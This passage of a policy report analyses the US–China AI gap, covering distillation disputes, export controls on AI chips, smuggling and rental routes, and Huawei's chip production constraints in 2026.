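| Epoch AI | Open-weight and closed models, January–May 2026 | 4 (6 under a stricter rule) |
| Mozilla | Open and closed models, by length of task | 4.4 |
| scaling01 | K3, looking backward | 4.4–5.3 |
| Epoch AI | Chinese and American models, 2023–2025 | 7 on average (4–14) |
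| CAISI | V4 Pro, including non-public tests | 8 |
| Ahmed | Chinese models, late 2026 | up to 9 |
| scaling01 | Time to match Mythos Preview, looking forward | 8.6–11 |

The smaller figures rest mostly on public tests or lenient matching. The lower half of the table is a better guide than the upper half to whether a leader could gain a decisive window. It suggests a lead of roughly six to nine months in general capability, though the lead in particular skills can be much shorter or disappear.

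### How a follower catches up

The cheapest way to catch up is to read research papers, which describe many of the methods behind frontier models. Chinese laboratories also publish methods of their own, which American companies can read too. Moonshot published a new way for the later layers of a model to draw on the output of earlier ones, then used it in K3. In Moonshot's experiments, a model built this way matched a standard one while using 20 per cent less training compute, according to *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works*.

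Papers leave out much of what a lab's researchers know, such as which experiments failed and how to keep a large training run from breaking down. Researchers take that knowledge with them when they change employers, and Chinese companies can recruit from the many Chinese-trained researchers who work in America. But a recruit's knowledge starts going out of date as soon as they leave their old lab, and they still need chips to use it.

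Distillation copies abilities more directly. The follower sends a strong model many thousands of questions, often chosen to draw out one skill such as coding, and trains its own model on the answers. In classic distillation, the follower also uses the probabilities that the strong model assigns to each possible next word, which carry far more information than the finished text. Outsiders usually cannot see these probabilities, but they can ask the strong model to grade their own model's attempts and use the grades in training.

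Companies routinely distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones. Distillation saves a follower much of the trial and error of finding good training examples, but it works best for the skills the follower thinks to ask about. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* raises the possibility that this limit explains why K3 was close to the frontier in coding but far behind in hacking.

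Stealing a model's weights would be faster than distillation. At one byte per parameter, a model of K3's size takes up 2.8 terabytes, which fits on one external hard drive and could be transferred in a little over six hours at one gigabit per second. The thief could run the model, train it further, or distil from it with full access to its output probabilities. The thief would not learn from the weights how the developer gathered its data or chose its training methods, and so would still have to work out how to build the next model. The American accusations of 2026, however, concern model outputs, not stolen weights.

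### The distillation dispute of 2026

Early in 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google accused Chinese companies of distilling their models on an industrial scale. The most widely quoted figures, more than 24,000 fake accounts and more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, come from Anthropic's accusation, which gave them as totals for DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. The Council on Foreign Relations commentary instead attributes them all to DeepSeek. The figures average fewer than 700 exchanges per account, so volume alone would not distinguish one of these accounts from a busy programmer's.

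On 23 April, the day before DeepSeek released V4, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy formally accused Chinese actors of large-scale campaigns to extract capabilities from American models. The administration said it would explore ways to hold them accountable, and the State Department told its diplomats to raise the matter with other governments. Jessica Brandt, in the same Council on Foreign Relations commentary, proposed going further by imposing financial sanctions on the companies involved and adding them to the Commerce Department's trade blacklist. By May both houses of Congress were working on bills, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had set up a joint mechanism against distillation, according to Fudan University's *America's "Adversarial Distillation" Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026). Mozilla reports that Washington also debated a ban affecting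 open models over the summer and decided against it.

Fudan University's article defends the Chinese side by arguing that distillation is a widely accepted industry technique, which American companies have recast as "intellectual property theft" and a threat to national security. The technique is widely accepted, and American companies use it too. For example, scaling01 suspects that Fable 5 is a smaller model distilled from Mythos Preview. But the accusation is about using fake accounts to copy a competitor's model without permission, and the technique's wide acceptance does not answer that.

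It is much less clear how much distillation has helped than whether it happened. McGuire writes that it saves DeepSeek hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars in research costs, but gives no calculation. scaling01 looked for signs of it in test scores and found that, from about August to October 2025, Chinese models began to improve faster than American ones on the Artificial Analysis index. Large-scale distillation would produce that pattern, but so would training towards well-known public tests or using methods that others had already discovered. The 16 million exchanges also cannot explain all of the progress, because a company still needs its own data, engineers and computing power to train a model with 2.8 trillion parameters.

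### Whether a follower can pass the leader

A follower that relies on distillation can only learn what its teacher already does, but it can move ahead in particular skills by learning from several teachers and adding training of its own. K3 ranked above every other model at designing web pages and matched Fable 5 at writing the low-level code that makes AI chips run efficiently. That code is useful in AI research because the faster it runs, the more experiments a lab can do on the same chips. In general capability, though, every model that set a new high on Epoch AI's index between 2023 and August 2026 was American.

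Projections also depend on the index. On the Artificial Analysis index, scaling01's trend lines show Moonshot overtaking Anthropic in February 2027 and Chinese models as a group moving ahead late that year. On Epoch's index, the national trend lines never cross. Anthropic was gaining 25 points a year, or 18 without Mythos Preview, compared with 16 for Z.ai and 14 for Moonshot. Epoch's index deserves more weight here because it adjusts for each test's difficulty, while the Artificial Analysis index is capped at 100, which leaves less room for the leader's score to rise. Neither projection allows for a new method that changes the trend, as reasoning models did.

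Some leading Chinese developers have been less optimistic about China's progress than much of the news coverage. At a summit at Tsinghua University before K3 came out, Lin Junyang, then technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, said that American labs had 10 to 100 times as much computing power as Chinese ones, according to eWeek's *China's AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US*. Tang Jie, the founder of Z.ai, said at the same meeting that the gap "may be widening", Egypt Independent reports. Both men are short of chips and so have reason to stress the shortage, but the argument is sound. A follower can run fewer experiments by copying the ones that worked, but to get ahead it has to run new ones, most of which fail.

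China may also care less about overtaking the leader than about staying close. Chan, a China specialist who testified to a House committee in April 2026, shared Ball's view that Beijing is not aiming for AGI. A model some months behind the best is often good enough for industry and public services.

American companies could make it harder for Chinese developers to catch up by keeping their strongest models private. Competitors could not query these models to distil them, and would learn less from them than from released products. The gap between public models might then shrink while the gap between the best models, including unreleased ones, grew. Chinese developers would have to rely on their own research, for which they need far more chips, or steal the weights.

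## American AI chips in China: sales, smuggling and rented computing power

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, but leading Chinese developers have kept using American-designed chips. Nvidia sold them weaker versions, smugglers supplied restricted chips, and data centres outside China legally rented them access to restricted chips. How much the controls lengthen the American lead depends on how much computing power Chinese developers obtain in these ways, and on how much a chip shortage slows a follower that can copy the leader's methods.

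### What counts as a restricted chip

The first rules, which BIS issued on 7 October 2022, covered a chip only if it had a total processing performance (TPP) of at least 4,800 and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. Nvidia's A100, then the standard chip for training, had a TPP of 4,992 and exchanged data at exactly 600 gigabytes per second. Its successor, the H100, has a TPP of 15,832.

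Nvidia kept its Chinese customers by selling them the A800 and H800, versions of the A100 and H100 that exchanged data with other chips at only 400 gigabytes per second. The slower link let Nvidia sell them freely even though the H800's TPP was more than three times the threshold. It also slows large training runs, which divide their work among thousands of chips that must constantly share results. Good engineers can hide much of the delay, as DeepSeek did when it trained V3, the model on which it built R1, on 2,048 H800s. R1, whose release shook American markets in January 2025, is therefore weak evidence of what a developer can do under tight controls.

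BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) closed this gap a year after the first rules. It dropped the link test, so a TPP of 4,800 alone was enough to restrict a data-centre chip. It also introduced performance density (TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres) to stop buyers from combining several small, powerful chips that each stayed below the limit. A lower tier of limits covered weaker chips.

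Nvidia designed the H20 to fit under these limits too. Its TPP of 2,368 was just below a limit of 2,400, and its density of 2.9 was just below a limit of 3.2. The H20 had 15 per cent of the H100's TPP but read from memory about a fifth faster. Running a model takes fairly little arithmetic for each word, but the chip has to read the model's parameters from memory repeatedly. The H20 was therefore poor for training models but good for running them, and running them became more important once reasoning models began to produce thousands of words before each answer.

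TSMC makes most of these chips in Taiwan, but the foreign direct product rule extends US export controls to goods made abroad with certain American technology, software or equipment, which every advanced chip factory uses. The rules also depend on the buyer. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips* notes that in 2023 BIS put two Chinese chip developers and their subsidiaries, 13 entities in all, on the Entity List, the Commerce Department's trade blacklist. Foundries in any country then needed a licence to send the listed companies the chips those companies had designed. Guidance issued in May 2026 repeated that exporters also need a licence to supply Chinese companies' subsidiaries outside China (BIS, 2026). Separate controls cover chipmaking machines and high-bandwidth memory.

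### The reversals of 2025 and 2026

In its last week in office, the Biden administration tried to extend the controls worldwide. BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), known as the Diffusion Rule, would have given close allies almost unrestricted access to AI chips, limited sales to most other countries and kept almost all sales to China blocked. It would also have required licences to export the weights of the most capable closed models. Industry and several allies protested, and in May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), BIS did not formally repeal most of it until November 2026, and until then companies could not be sure which provisions still applied.

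The US government reversed its policy on the H20 more quickly. In April 2025 it told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell the chip to China, and Nvidia wrote off $4.5 billion. In July the government said it would grant the licences, and in August Nvidia agreed to give it 15 per cent of the revenue from those sales. The Institute for Progress, a think tank arguing against the sale of stronger chips, reported later that year that the government had approved only limited quantities.

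By then Beijing was itself discouraging purchases. On 31 July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in the H20, which Nvidia denied. The Financial Times reported that in September the regulator told large technology companies to stop buying the RTX Pro 6000D, another chip Nvidia had made for China.

In December 2025 President Trump said he would allow sales of the H200 in return for 25 per cent of the proceeds. The H200 has the same TPP as the H100, 6.7 times that of the H20, and its memory is larger and faster than the H100's. Six days earlier, in *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*, Chhabra (2025), Anthropic's head of national security, had urged a Senate subcommittee to resist such sales.

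BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put the decision into effect in January. BIS had previously presumed that it would refuse such applications, but it would now consider each one individually if the chip had a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The H200 and AMD's MI325X, which has a TPP of about 20,900, fall within these limits, but Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips do not. BIS also capped a maker's sales of each chip to China at half its sales of that chip in America. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) interprets the decision as a wider willingness to allow managed access instead of strict exclusion.

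According to *Assessing Outcomes of H200 Exports to China*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, sales at the cap would raise China's total processing power by more than 250 per cent over its projected level for 2026. With 280,000 H200s, DeepSeek alone would match Colossus 2, one of the largest American data centres, as it stood that March. But even if Washington might permit sales on that scale, Beijing was still wary. In January Chinese customs officials reportedly told importers that they could not bring in the H200, although the government later allowed some purchases. The newsletter AI Central argues that Chinese planners learned from each American reversal that Washington could withdraw access at any time.

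### Smuggled chips

Most known smuggling schemes ran through Southeast Asia. A company there orders servers, which the maker can legally ship to it, and then sends them on to China. In March 2026, American prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two other people with running such a scheme. They alleged that a Southeast Asian company bought about $2.5 billion of servers and that the accused set out non-working replicas for inspectors to find. They did not charge Supermicro. AI Central counts three smuggling prosecutions that month. Congress was also considering the Chip Security Act at the time, a bill that would require tracking technology in exported chips.

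The Megaspeed case could be several times larger, but the evidence is weaker. Megaspeed, a cloud company based in Singapore, reportedly made $12 billion of deals with Nvidia for AI chips. Some of the chips may have gone to China, according to Johnson's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026). On 23 November 2026 the Commerce Department added Megaspeed and six other firms to the Entity List. The listing cites a significant risk of diversion but does not state that any took place, as Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) notes. Megaspeed has denied wrongdoing, according to *US blacklists Megaspeed, targeting firm central to Nvidia crisis* (2026).

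The Megaspeed case also raised doubts about enforcement. Rhodium Group recounts reports that the Commerce Department paused its investigation after Nvidia's general counsel contacted BIS, then delayed blacklisting Megaspeed for months. Commerce acted only after a scandal over Jensen Huang's relationship with a former Megaspeed executive, whom US intelligence officials reportedly suspect of links to Chinese intelligence. On 3 December Huang told the Senate Banking Committee that smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia chips into China. NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) describes this as the first time he had acknowledged the smuggling. Huang maintained that Nvidia had complied with the controls, according to Mollman's *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (2026).

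Nobody knows how many restricted chips have reached China. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, gives the largest recent estimate, that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts of power have ended up there. Part of the evidence is that China reports 75 times as much in server imports from Taiwan as Taiwan reports in server exports to China. Such a gap can arise because Taiwan records the country it ships a server to, while China records the country that made it. A server that travels from Taiwan to Malaysia and on to China appears in Taiwan's figures as a sale to Malaysia and in China's as an import from Taiwan.

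The mismatch alone does not prove smuggling, because the same customs category includes ordinary servers that anyone may sell to China. Prices are a better clue, because the servers that reached China from Malaysia and Indonesia cost $350,000 to $450,000 each on average, far more than an ordinary server, and the average jumped in 2026. Nanos and colleagues put the value of this trade at at least $11 billion for the year. But trade statistics do not separate smuggled chips from licensed ones, so some of these servers could contain H200s that Washington had approved.

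At $400,000 for a server with eight chips, the $2.5 billion in the Supermicro case would buy about 50,000 chips, and the $11 billion in the trade data would buy about 220,000. If each chip draws 1.5 kilowatts, including its share of the server and the cooling, 1.5 gigawatts corresponds to about a million chips. The million-chip figure may cover several years, and most of it rests on private data that SemiAnalysis sells to subscribers. Even 220,000 chips is close to the 280,000 H200s that would put DeepSeek level with Colossus 2, although smuggled chips go to many different buyers.

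A senior State Department official told Reuters in 2025 that DeepSeek, a leading AI developer, had tried to obtain advanced chips through shell companies in Southeast Asia. An interagency committee approved adding DeepSeek to the Entity List that year, but the Commerce Department did not publish the listing.

### Rented chips and the rule of November 2026

*Securing the AGI Laurel*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), argues that the export controls are about AI and the computing power it requires, and only incidentally about semiconductors. If so, renting chips matters as much as buying them, because a Chinese developer can send its data and code to a data centre in Malaysia, train a model there and download the weights.

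Until November 2026, the owner of a data centre could legally rent a Chinese company the same chips that it could not sell to that company. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, by the law firm Wiley Rein, traces this gap to an advisory opinion of January 2009, in which BIS concluded that providing computing capacity over a network was not an export. BIS confirmed the opinion in 2014, eight years before it restricted any AI chips.

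The new rule, which took effect on 19 November, requires a licence when a supplier knows that its chips will go into a data centre that provides more than 12,000,000 TPP of computing power to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. BIS (2026) announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written and directed the rule. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a Council on Foreign Relations fellow who had never seen a BIS rule come from outside the agency.

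The threshold equals about 760 H100s (12,000,000 ÷ 15,832) or about 330 of Nvidia's newer B200s, which have a TPP of about 36,000. DeepSeek reported that the final training run for V3 took 2.8 million chip-hours on H800s, which have the same TPP as H100s. A customer with 760 H800s could repeat that run in about five months. A run of 10^26 operations, a common yardstick for frontier models, would take the same customer about ten years at typical efficiency. The threshold therefore allows enough computing power for small companies and university projects, but not for training frontier models.

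Several provisions make the limit harder to avoid. Data centres count as one if their owner networks them to work as a single system, so an operator cannot get around the limit by splitting a large cluster into buildings of 700 chips each. The rule also applies if an owner buys chips for a permitted use and later rents them to Chinese customers. Morrison Foerster notes that the usual exemption from US export law for foreign products with only a little American content does not apply here.

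The rule also requires a licence to ship advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which the commerce secretary judged to have a "higher-than-normal risk" of diversion. Qualifying American companies that operate there are exempt if the exporter reports the transaction. Data centres that already serve Chinese customers above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. Washington cannot switch off chips already in Malaysia, so its main threat against an operator that ignores the deadline is to refuse it chips in future.

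The early effects were large. Nanos and colleagues cite reports that Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to stop sending AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries, that banks froze loans for related projects, and that some data-centre owners were trying to sell their chips. SemiAnalysis has counted $12.58 billion of cloud business that customers or suppliers delayed or cancelled after the rule, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). That total is better evidence of how much Chinese companies were renting than of how much they will lose permanently, because suppliers often halt business while their lawyers study a new rule.

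Chinese companies can still build data centres in the United States and use them from abroad, according to Nanos and colleagues. A company could also rent 700 chips from each of many unconnected operators. Chips spread out this way would be nearly useless for training a large model, which requires them to work together, but adequate for serving users, because each copy of a model runs separately. SemiAnalysis expects Chinese laboratories to train their models at home and run them overseas.

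### How large a gap the controls could leave

Rhodium Group estimated how different policies would change the compute gap. It measures the gap as the computing power installed in the United States divided by the computing power available to Chinese firms, including what they rent abroad. In its transactional scenario, President Trump makes deals with Beijing and lets Chinese companies rent American chips through the large American cloud companies. In its strict scenario, the administration and Congress shut down smuggling and remote access and withdraw the H200 licences. The gap in 2030 also depends on how fast China expands its own chip production.

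| Policy | Gap in 2027 | Gap in 2030, slow Chinese chip growth | Gap in 2030, fast Chinese chip growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transactional | 7 times | 5 times | 3 times |
| Strict enforcement | 12 times | 17 times | 5 times |

Strict enforcement would double the gap in 2027, from six times to twelve. By 2030, China's own factories would matter as much as American policy. If they expand slowly, strict enforcement would make the gap 3.4 times what it would be under the transactional policy, but only 1.7 times if they expand fast. Rhodium Group thinks the most likely outcome is a muddle between the two scenarios, because Washington fears Chinese retaliation and the president's advisers disagree. It also thinks either policy would require closing the smuggling and rental routes, since Washington cannot bargain with access that Chinese companies can get without its permission.

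### The case for selling

Jensen Huang argues that tighter controls speed up Chinese self-reliance and give up the chance to keep China dependent on American chips. Most AI developers write their software for Nvidia's chips, and switching to another maker's takes time and money. As long as Chinese companies can buy from Nvidia, they have little reason to switch to Huawei's weaker products. Once they can't, Huawei gains a protected market, the revenue to improve its chips and thousands of engineers who fix the faults in its software. Huang said in October 2025 that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market for advanced AI chips had fallen from 95 per cent to zero.

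Nvidia would earn billions from Chinese sales, but Huang's argument does not depend on his motives, and others without that financial stake make part of it. The Cipher Brief's *Export Controls Backfire* contends that the controls have promoted Chinese self-reliance and an innovation ecosystem independent of the West, though it concedes that they bought time.

Defenders of the controls reply that Beijing would have pursued self-reliance anyway. China set up a national fund for its chip industry in 2014 and made semiconductors a priority of its "Made in China 2025" plan a year later, long before Washington restricted AI chips. Chhabra told the Senate that the Communist Party would accept dependence on American technology only until China could make everything itself. Anthropic has its own interest here, but Beijing tells Chinese companies not to buy Nvidia's chips, so it is unlikely to let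 them become dependent on those chips.

Another reply is that Huawei is limited by how many chips it can make, so more customers would not help it. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* assumes that Huawei could make 800,000 AI chips in 2025, double the highest public estimate, and four million in 2027. Even then, the total computing power of its output would fall from about 5 per cent of Nvidia's in 2025 to 2 per cent in 2027. If China cannot make enough chips for its own developers, imports would mostly add to the domestic supply rather than displace it.

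Suppose, in Huang's favour, that American policy completely determines whether Chinese chipmaking succeeds, so that strict controls produce fast growth and sales produce slow growth. Rhodium Group's figures would then put the gap in 2030 at five times under either policy, and the strict policy would have given the United States the larger advantage until then. Huang's case therefore has to rest on the years after 2030, when American controls could no longer constrain a self-sufficient China, or on the value of keeping China dependent on American chips.

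Chips that China has already bought may give Washington little leverage. If Washington stopped sales during a crisis over Taiwan, the chips already in Chinese data centres would keep working for years. Rented computing power gives more leverage, because an American cloud company could cut off its customers in an hour. But that gives Beijing good reason not to rely on rented chips for anything important.

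### Whether fewer chips mean a longer lead

The American lead has not obviously grown since the controls began. Chinese models were seven months behind on average from 2023 to 2025, and six to nine months is still a reasonable estimate of the gap. But this is a poor test of strict controls, because Nvidia could sell China the H800 until late 2023 and the H20 for most of the time from then until April 2025, and Chinese companies could rent almost any chip until November 2026.

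A deeper objection to export controls is that better algorithms matter more than additional chips. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (4 December 2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote that algorithmic progress has driven most of the growth in model capabilities in recent years. Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10^26 operations. At typical efficiency, a run of that size takes about 33,000 H100s for three months, and the Supermicro case alone involved perhaps 50,000 chips. If export controls leak at all, a determined Chinese company can gather enough chips for one such run. Kaplan's evidence is more credible because it weakens Anthropic's own case for tighter controls.

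A rough calculation indicates how many months a shortage of chips might still be worth. Suppose better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given ability by a factor *r* each year, and each country's compute grows by a factor *k* each year. If the follower has 1/*g* of the leader's compute, it can afford the leader's current model after *t* years, when (*rk*)^*t* = *g*. This gives

*t* = ln *g* / (ln *r* + ln *k*).

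Ho and colleagues, in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), estimated that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. Epoch AI has estimated that the world's AI computing capacity roughly triples each year. With *r* = 6 and *k* = 3, Rhodium Group's gaps translate into these lags:

| Compute gap | Lag in months |
|---|---|
| 3 times | 4.6 |
| 5 times | 6.7 |
| 7 times | 8.1 |
| 12 times | 10.3 |
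| 17 times | 11.8 |

A sevenfold gap in compute produces a lag of about eight months. That is within the range testers have measured, though partly by luck. The formula assumes that the follower learns every new method immediately and that both sides devote the same share of their compute to their best model. By this formula, strict enforcement would lengthen the lead by about two months in 2027 and by two to five months in 2030. That is a real gain, but well short of the 12-to-24-month lead that Anthropic thinks is possible.

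Anthropic's larger figure depends on its claim that compute also produces better algorithms, because researchers use it to run experiments. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that OpenAI had spent most of its 2024 research compute on experiments and other development work rather than on the final training of the models it released. Kaplan likewise calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. If so, some of the algorithmic progress that Kaplan describes came from having the chips, and the two are not competing explanations of the American lead.

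Whether that progress lengthens the lead depends on secrecy. If Chinese developers can read about a new method or infer it from a released product, as they did with reasoning models, American experiments benefit both sides and the table gives a fair estimate. If American companies keep their methods secret, Chinese algorithms might improve only fourfold a year while American ones improve sixfold. A twelvefold compute gap would then mean a lag of 12 months at first, growing every year. The effect would be stronger if AI systems ran experiments themselves, because chips would then run the AI researchers as well as their experiments.

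A compute gap matters even if the two countries' models are equally good, because a country with twelve times the compute can run twelve times as many copies. For a short window of superiority, the extra copies may be worth more than a few more months of lead. But American companies use much of their compute to serve paying customers, so the government would have to take over some of it to gain a military advantage from the extra copies.

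## Huawei and the attempt to make AI chips without foreign tools

Huawei's new AI chip for 2026, the Ascend 950, has less processing power than its predecessor, the Ascend 910C. Its total processing performance (TPP) is 8,000, compared with about 12,000 for the 910C, and is about half that of Nvidia's four-year-old H100. TSMC in Taiwan reportedly made many of the 910C's processors, but the 950 depends on SMIC, China's leading foundry. Epoch AI thinks Huawei cut the processor's area by 40 per cent because SMIC cannot make large chips reliably enough.

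A company can redesign a chip in a year or two, but it takes much longer to copy the factories and machines that turn a design into millions of working chips. Foreign companies control the parts of that process that are hardest to copy. How long America's advantage in computing power lasts therefore depends largely on when China can make chips without those companies.

### What an AI chip needs

A lithography machine prints a circuit by shining light through a patterned plate onto a wafer, a silicon disc with a light-sensitive coating. Finer features let more transistors, the switches that do the computing, fit on each square millimetre. EUV light can print finer features than DUV because its wavelength is shorter, at 13.5 nanometres (billionths of a metre) against 193 for the best DUV light. Each ASML EUV machine has more than 100,000 components, and the company relies on 5,100 suppliers,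 according to AI Futures Project's *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress*. The Dutch government has kept EUV machines out of China since 2019, at Washington's urging. ASML also sells almost all immersion DUV machines, which put a film of water between the lens and the wafer to focus the light more sharply.

The foundry then cuts the wafer into pieces called dies. Yield is the share of dies that work. One flaw can ruin a die, so large dies fail more often. If flaws occur at random with density *D*, the chance that a die of area *A* has none is

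*Y* = e^(−*DA*).

In an example from Epoch AI, 70 per cent of phone chips measuring 137 square millimetres work. At the same density of flaws, only 12 per cent of 800-square-millimetre AI dies would work. By the same formula, about 18 per cent of dies the size of the 910C's would work, compared with 35 per cent of dies the size of the 950's. The smaller dies would therefore give Huawei about twice as much working silicon from each wafer.

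The processor also needs HBM, a type of stacked memory. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron dominate its production. *Where China's AI chip supply chain stands in 2026* (2026), from the Slovak research institute CEIAS, puts CXMT, China's leading memory maker, three to four years behind them.

In the last step, packaging, a factory mounts the processor dies and the memory on a base with thousands of fine connections. China is strongest at this step because foreign chip companies have sent it packaging work for decades. Even so, a bad connection can waste every good die in the package.

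### Fine patterns from coarse light

SMIC makes up for its lack of EUV machines with multipatterning. An immersion DUV machine can print lines no finer than about 40 nanometres in one exposure. For anything finer, SMIC splits a layer's pattern into several coarser ones. It prints and etches the first, coats the wafer again, and prints the next in the gaps.

Each extra exposure takes machine time. ASML's best immersion machine handles 330 wafers an hour, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (2026). If a layer needs four exposures, the machine finishes it on only about 82 wafers an hour, and the factory needs more etching and coating equipment. The exposures must also align to within a few nanometres, and errors reduce the yield. Companies that can buy EUV machines use them partly to avoid these problems. ASML's chief executive told analysts in July that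 memory makers were replacing multipatterning with "more cost-effective single-exposure EUV", Tom's Hardware reported.

SMIC's best process in mass production, N+3, fits 113 million transistors on a square millimetre. The TSMC process used for Nvidia's new Rubin chips fits 224 million, and Epoch AI expects TSMC to keep this twofold advantage through 2030. CEIAS estimates that Chinese processor manufacturing is three to five years behind TSMC. That looks like an underestimate, because TSMC began mass production of 7-nanometre chips in 2018 and SMIC's best process is only somewhat better than that generation.

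N+3 may be a poor process for AI chips. TechInsights took apart a Huawei phone chip, and its *Can China even build data center AI chips?* (2026) concluded that the process worked for phones but that yields would be too low for data-centre chips. Epoch AI nevertheless identifies N+3 as the process behind the Ascend 950. Smaller dies may have made yields tolerable, but Huawei does not publish them, so outsiders cannot tell how much of its output it discards.

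### The controls and their gaps

China made its 7-nanometre chips on DUV machines it had stockpiled from ASML before the restrictions took effect, as CSIS's *Breakthroughs or Boasts?* points out. It imported about 180 DUV machines between 2021 and 2024. Later rules blocked many advanced models and limited which factories could import the rest, but some Chinese factories can still buy the NXT:1980Di, an immersion machine that can make 7-nanometre chips.

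China also depends on foreign servicing for its lithography machines, which need regular maintenance. Former ASML chief executive Peter Wennink has said the company can service most of its machines in China, though not with American spare parts. The MATCH Act, a bill introduced in Congress in April 2026, would ban sales and servicing of immersion DUV machines and give the Netherlands and Japan 150 days to follow. The servicing ban would do more immediate damage, because every advanced chip China makes depends on ASML machines already installed there. Chinese factories are preparing for it by hiring independent engineers and buying parts on the grey market.

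China had enough warning of the controls on high-bandwidth memory (HBM) to stock up. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese companies bought about 13 million stacks of HBM in the last months of 2024, before the restrictions took effect, and that Huawei received most of them. Smugglers have since brought in more, though Epoch AI calls its figures for that trade highly speculative.

After American rules cut it off from TSMC, Huawei also bought about $500 million of TSMC's wafers through another company, Sophgo. By the Council on Foreign Relations' count, TSMC made nearly three million Ascend dies in 2023 and 2024. BIS responded in January 2025 with the foundry due diligence rule. A foundry must now presume that an advanced processor is a restricted data-centre chip unless BIS has approved or authorised its designer, or there is acceptable evidence that the chip is less powerful. A front company can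 therefore no longer get chips made simply by describing them as harmless. According to Morrison Foerster, BIS narrowed the ways to overcome this presumption in November 2026, depending on where the designer or its ultimate parent is based.

### How much Huawei makes

The most widely quoted forecast is that Huawei would produce 4 per cent as much total computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 per cent as much in 2027. Anthropic's paper *2028* uses both figures to argue that China's chip industry is not catching up. They are the high estimates in the CFR analysis of December 2025, which multiplied the number of chips each company might make by the chips' TPP. Its middle estimates were under 3 per cent for 2026 and 1 per cent for 2027.

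Epoch AI has since made a more detailed estimate, based on how much memory Huawei could obtain. In that estimate, Huawei's 1.5 million chips in 2026 are equivalent to 880,000 H100s, while Nvidia's 5.9 million are equivalent to 23 million.

| Estimate | Huawei's chips | Share of Nvidia's computing power |
|---|---|---|
| CFR, middle, 2026 | 1 million | under 3% |
| CFR, high, 2026 | 2 million | 4% |
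| Epoch AI, 2026 | 1.5 million | under 4% |
| CFR, middle, 2027 | 2 million | 1% |
| CFR, high, 2027 | 4 million | 2% |

The 4 per cent figure has therefore held up well, since the upper end of Epoch AI's uncertainty range is only 6 per cent. CFR's high figure for 2025, 800,000 chips, matches Epoch AI's later estimate, so Huawei made more chips than most analysts expected. But much of that output relied on foreign parts that Huawei cannot easily replace.

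In Epoch AI's breakdown of Huawei's chips for 2026, half, or 750,000, are the 950PR, a version of the 950 that uses slower memory than HBM. It suits the first stage of answering a question, when the model reads the user's text, which needs a lot of arithmetic but less memory traffic. Another 430,000 are 910Cs with stockpiled or smuggled HBM. Huawei can make only about 320,000 of the 950DT, the version with fast memory, and a quarter of those use smuggled HBM. DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 950DTs in one data centre in Inner Mongolia, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026). That would take half of the 950DTs in Epoch AI's breakdown.

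Huawei has raised the 950DT's price by 60 per cent, citing tight supplies of components. *Huawei claims it has designed its way around HBM* (Peddie, 2026) reports that in December the company asked prospective buyers of the next model, the 960DT, to supply their own HBM. Huawei's researchers plan to present a custom memory design in February. Its connections are twice as wide as those of HBM4, the newest standard, but a research design will not relieve the shortage soon.

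China's memory production is growing fast from a low base. CXMT was devoting about 5,000 wafers a month to HBM at the end of 2025, and SemiAnalysis expects that to reach 100,000 in 2028. On that forecast, Nvidia's supply of usable HBM would fall from 73 times what Chinese producers supply to Huawei in 2026 to 11 times in 2028. But Epoch AI expects Nvidia's advantage in computing power per gigabyte of memory to rise from 2.7 times to 9 times over the same period. Together, these figures imply that Nvidia would produce about 200 times as much computing power as Huawei could without foreign memory in 2026, and about 100 times as much in 2028.

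The performance gap between individual chips is growing too. Nvidia's B300 performs 6.75 times as many operations per second as Huawei's Ascend 950 on 4-bit numbers, and Epoch AI expects the ratio between the two companies' best chips to reach 17.5 in 2027. Huawei plans to double its chips' performance with each generation, but the Ascend 970, due in late 2028, would only roughly match the B200, which Nvidia released in late 2024.

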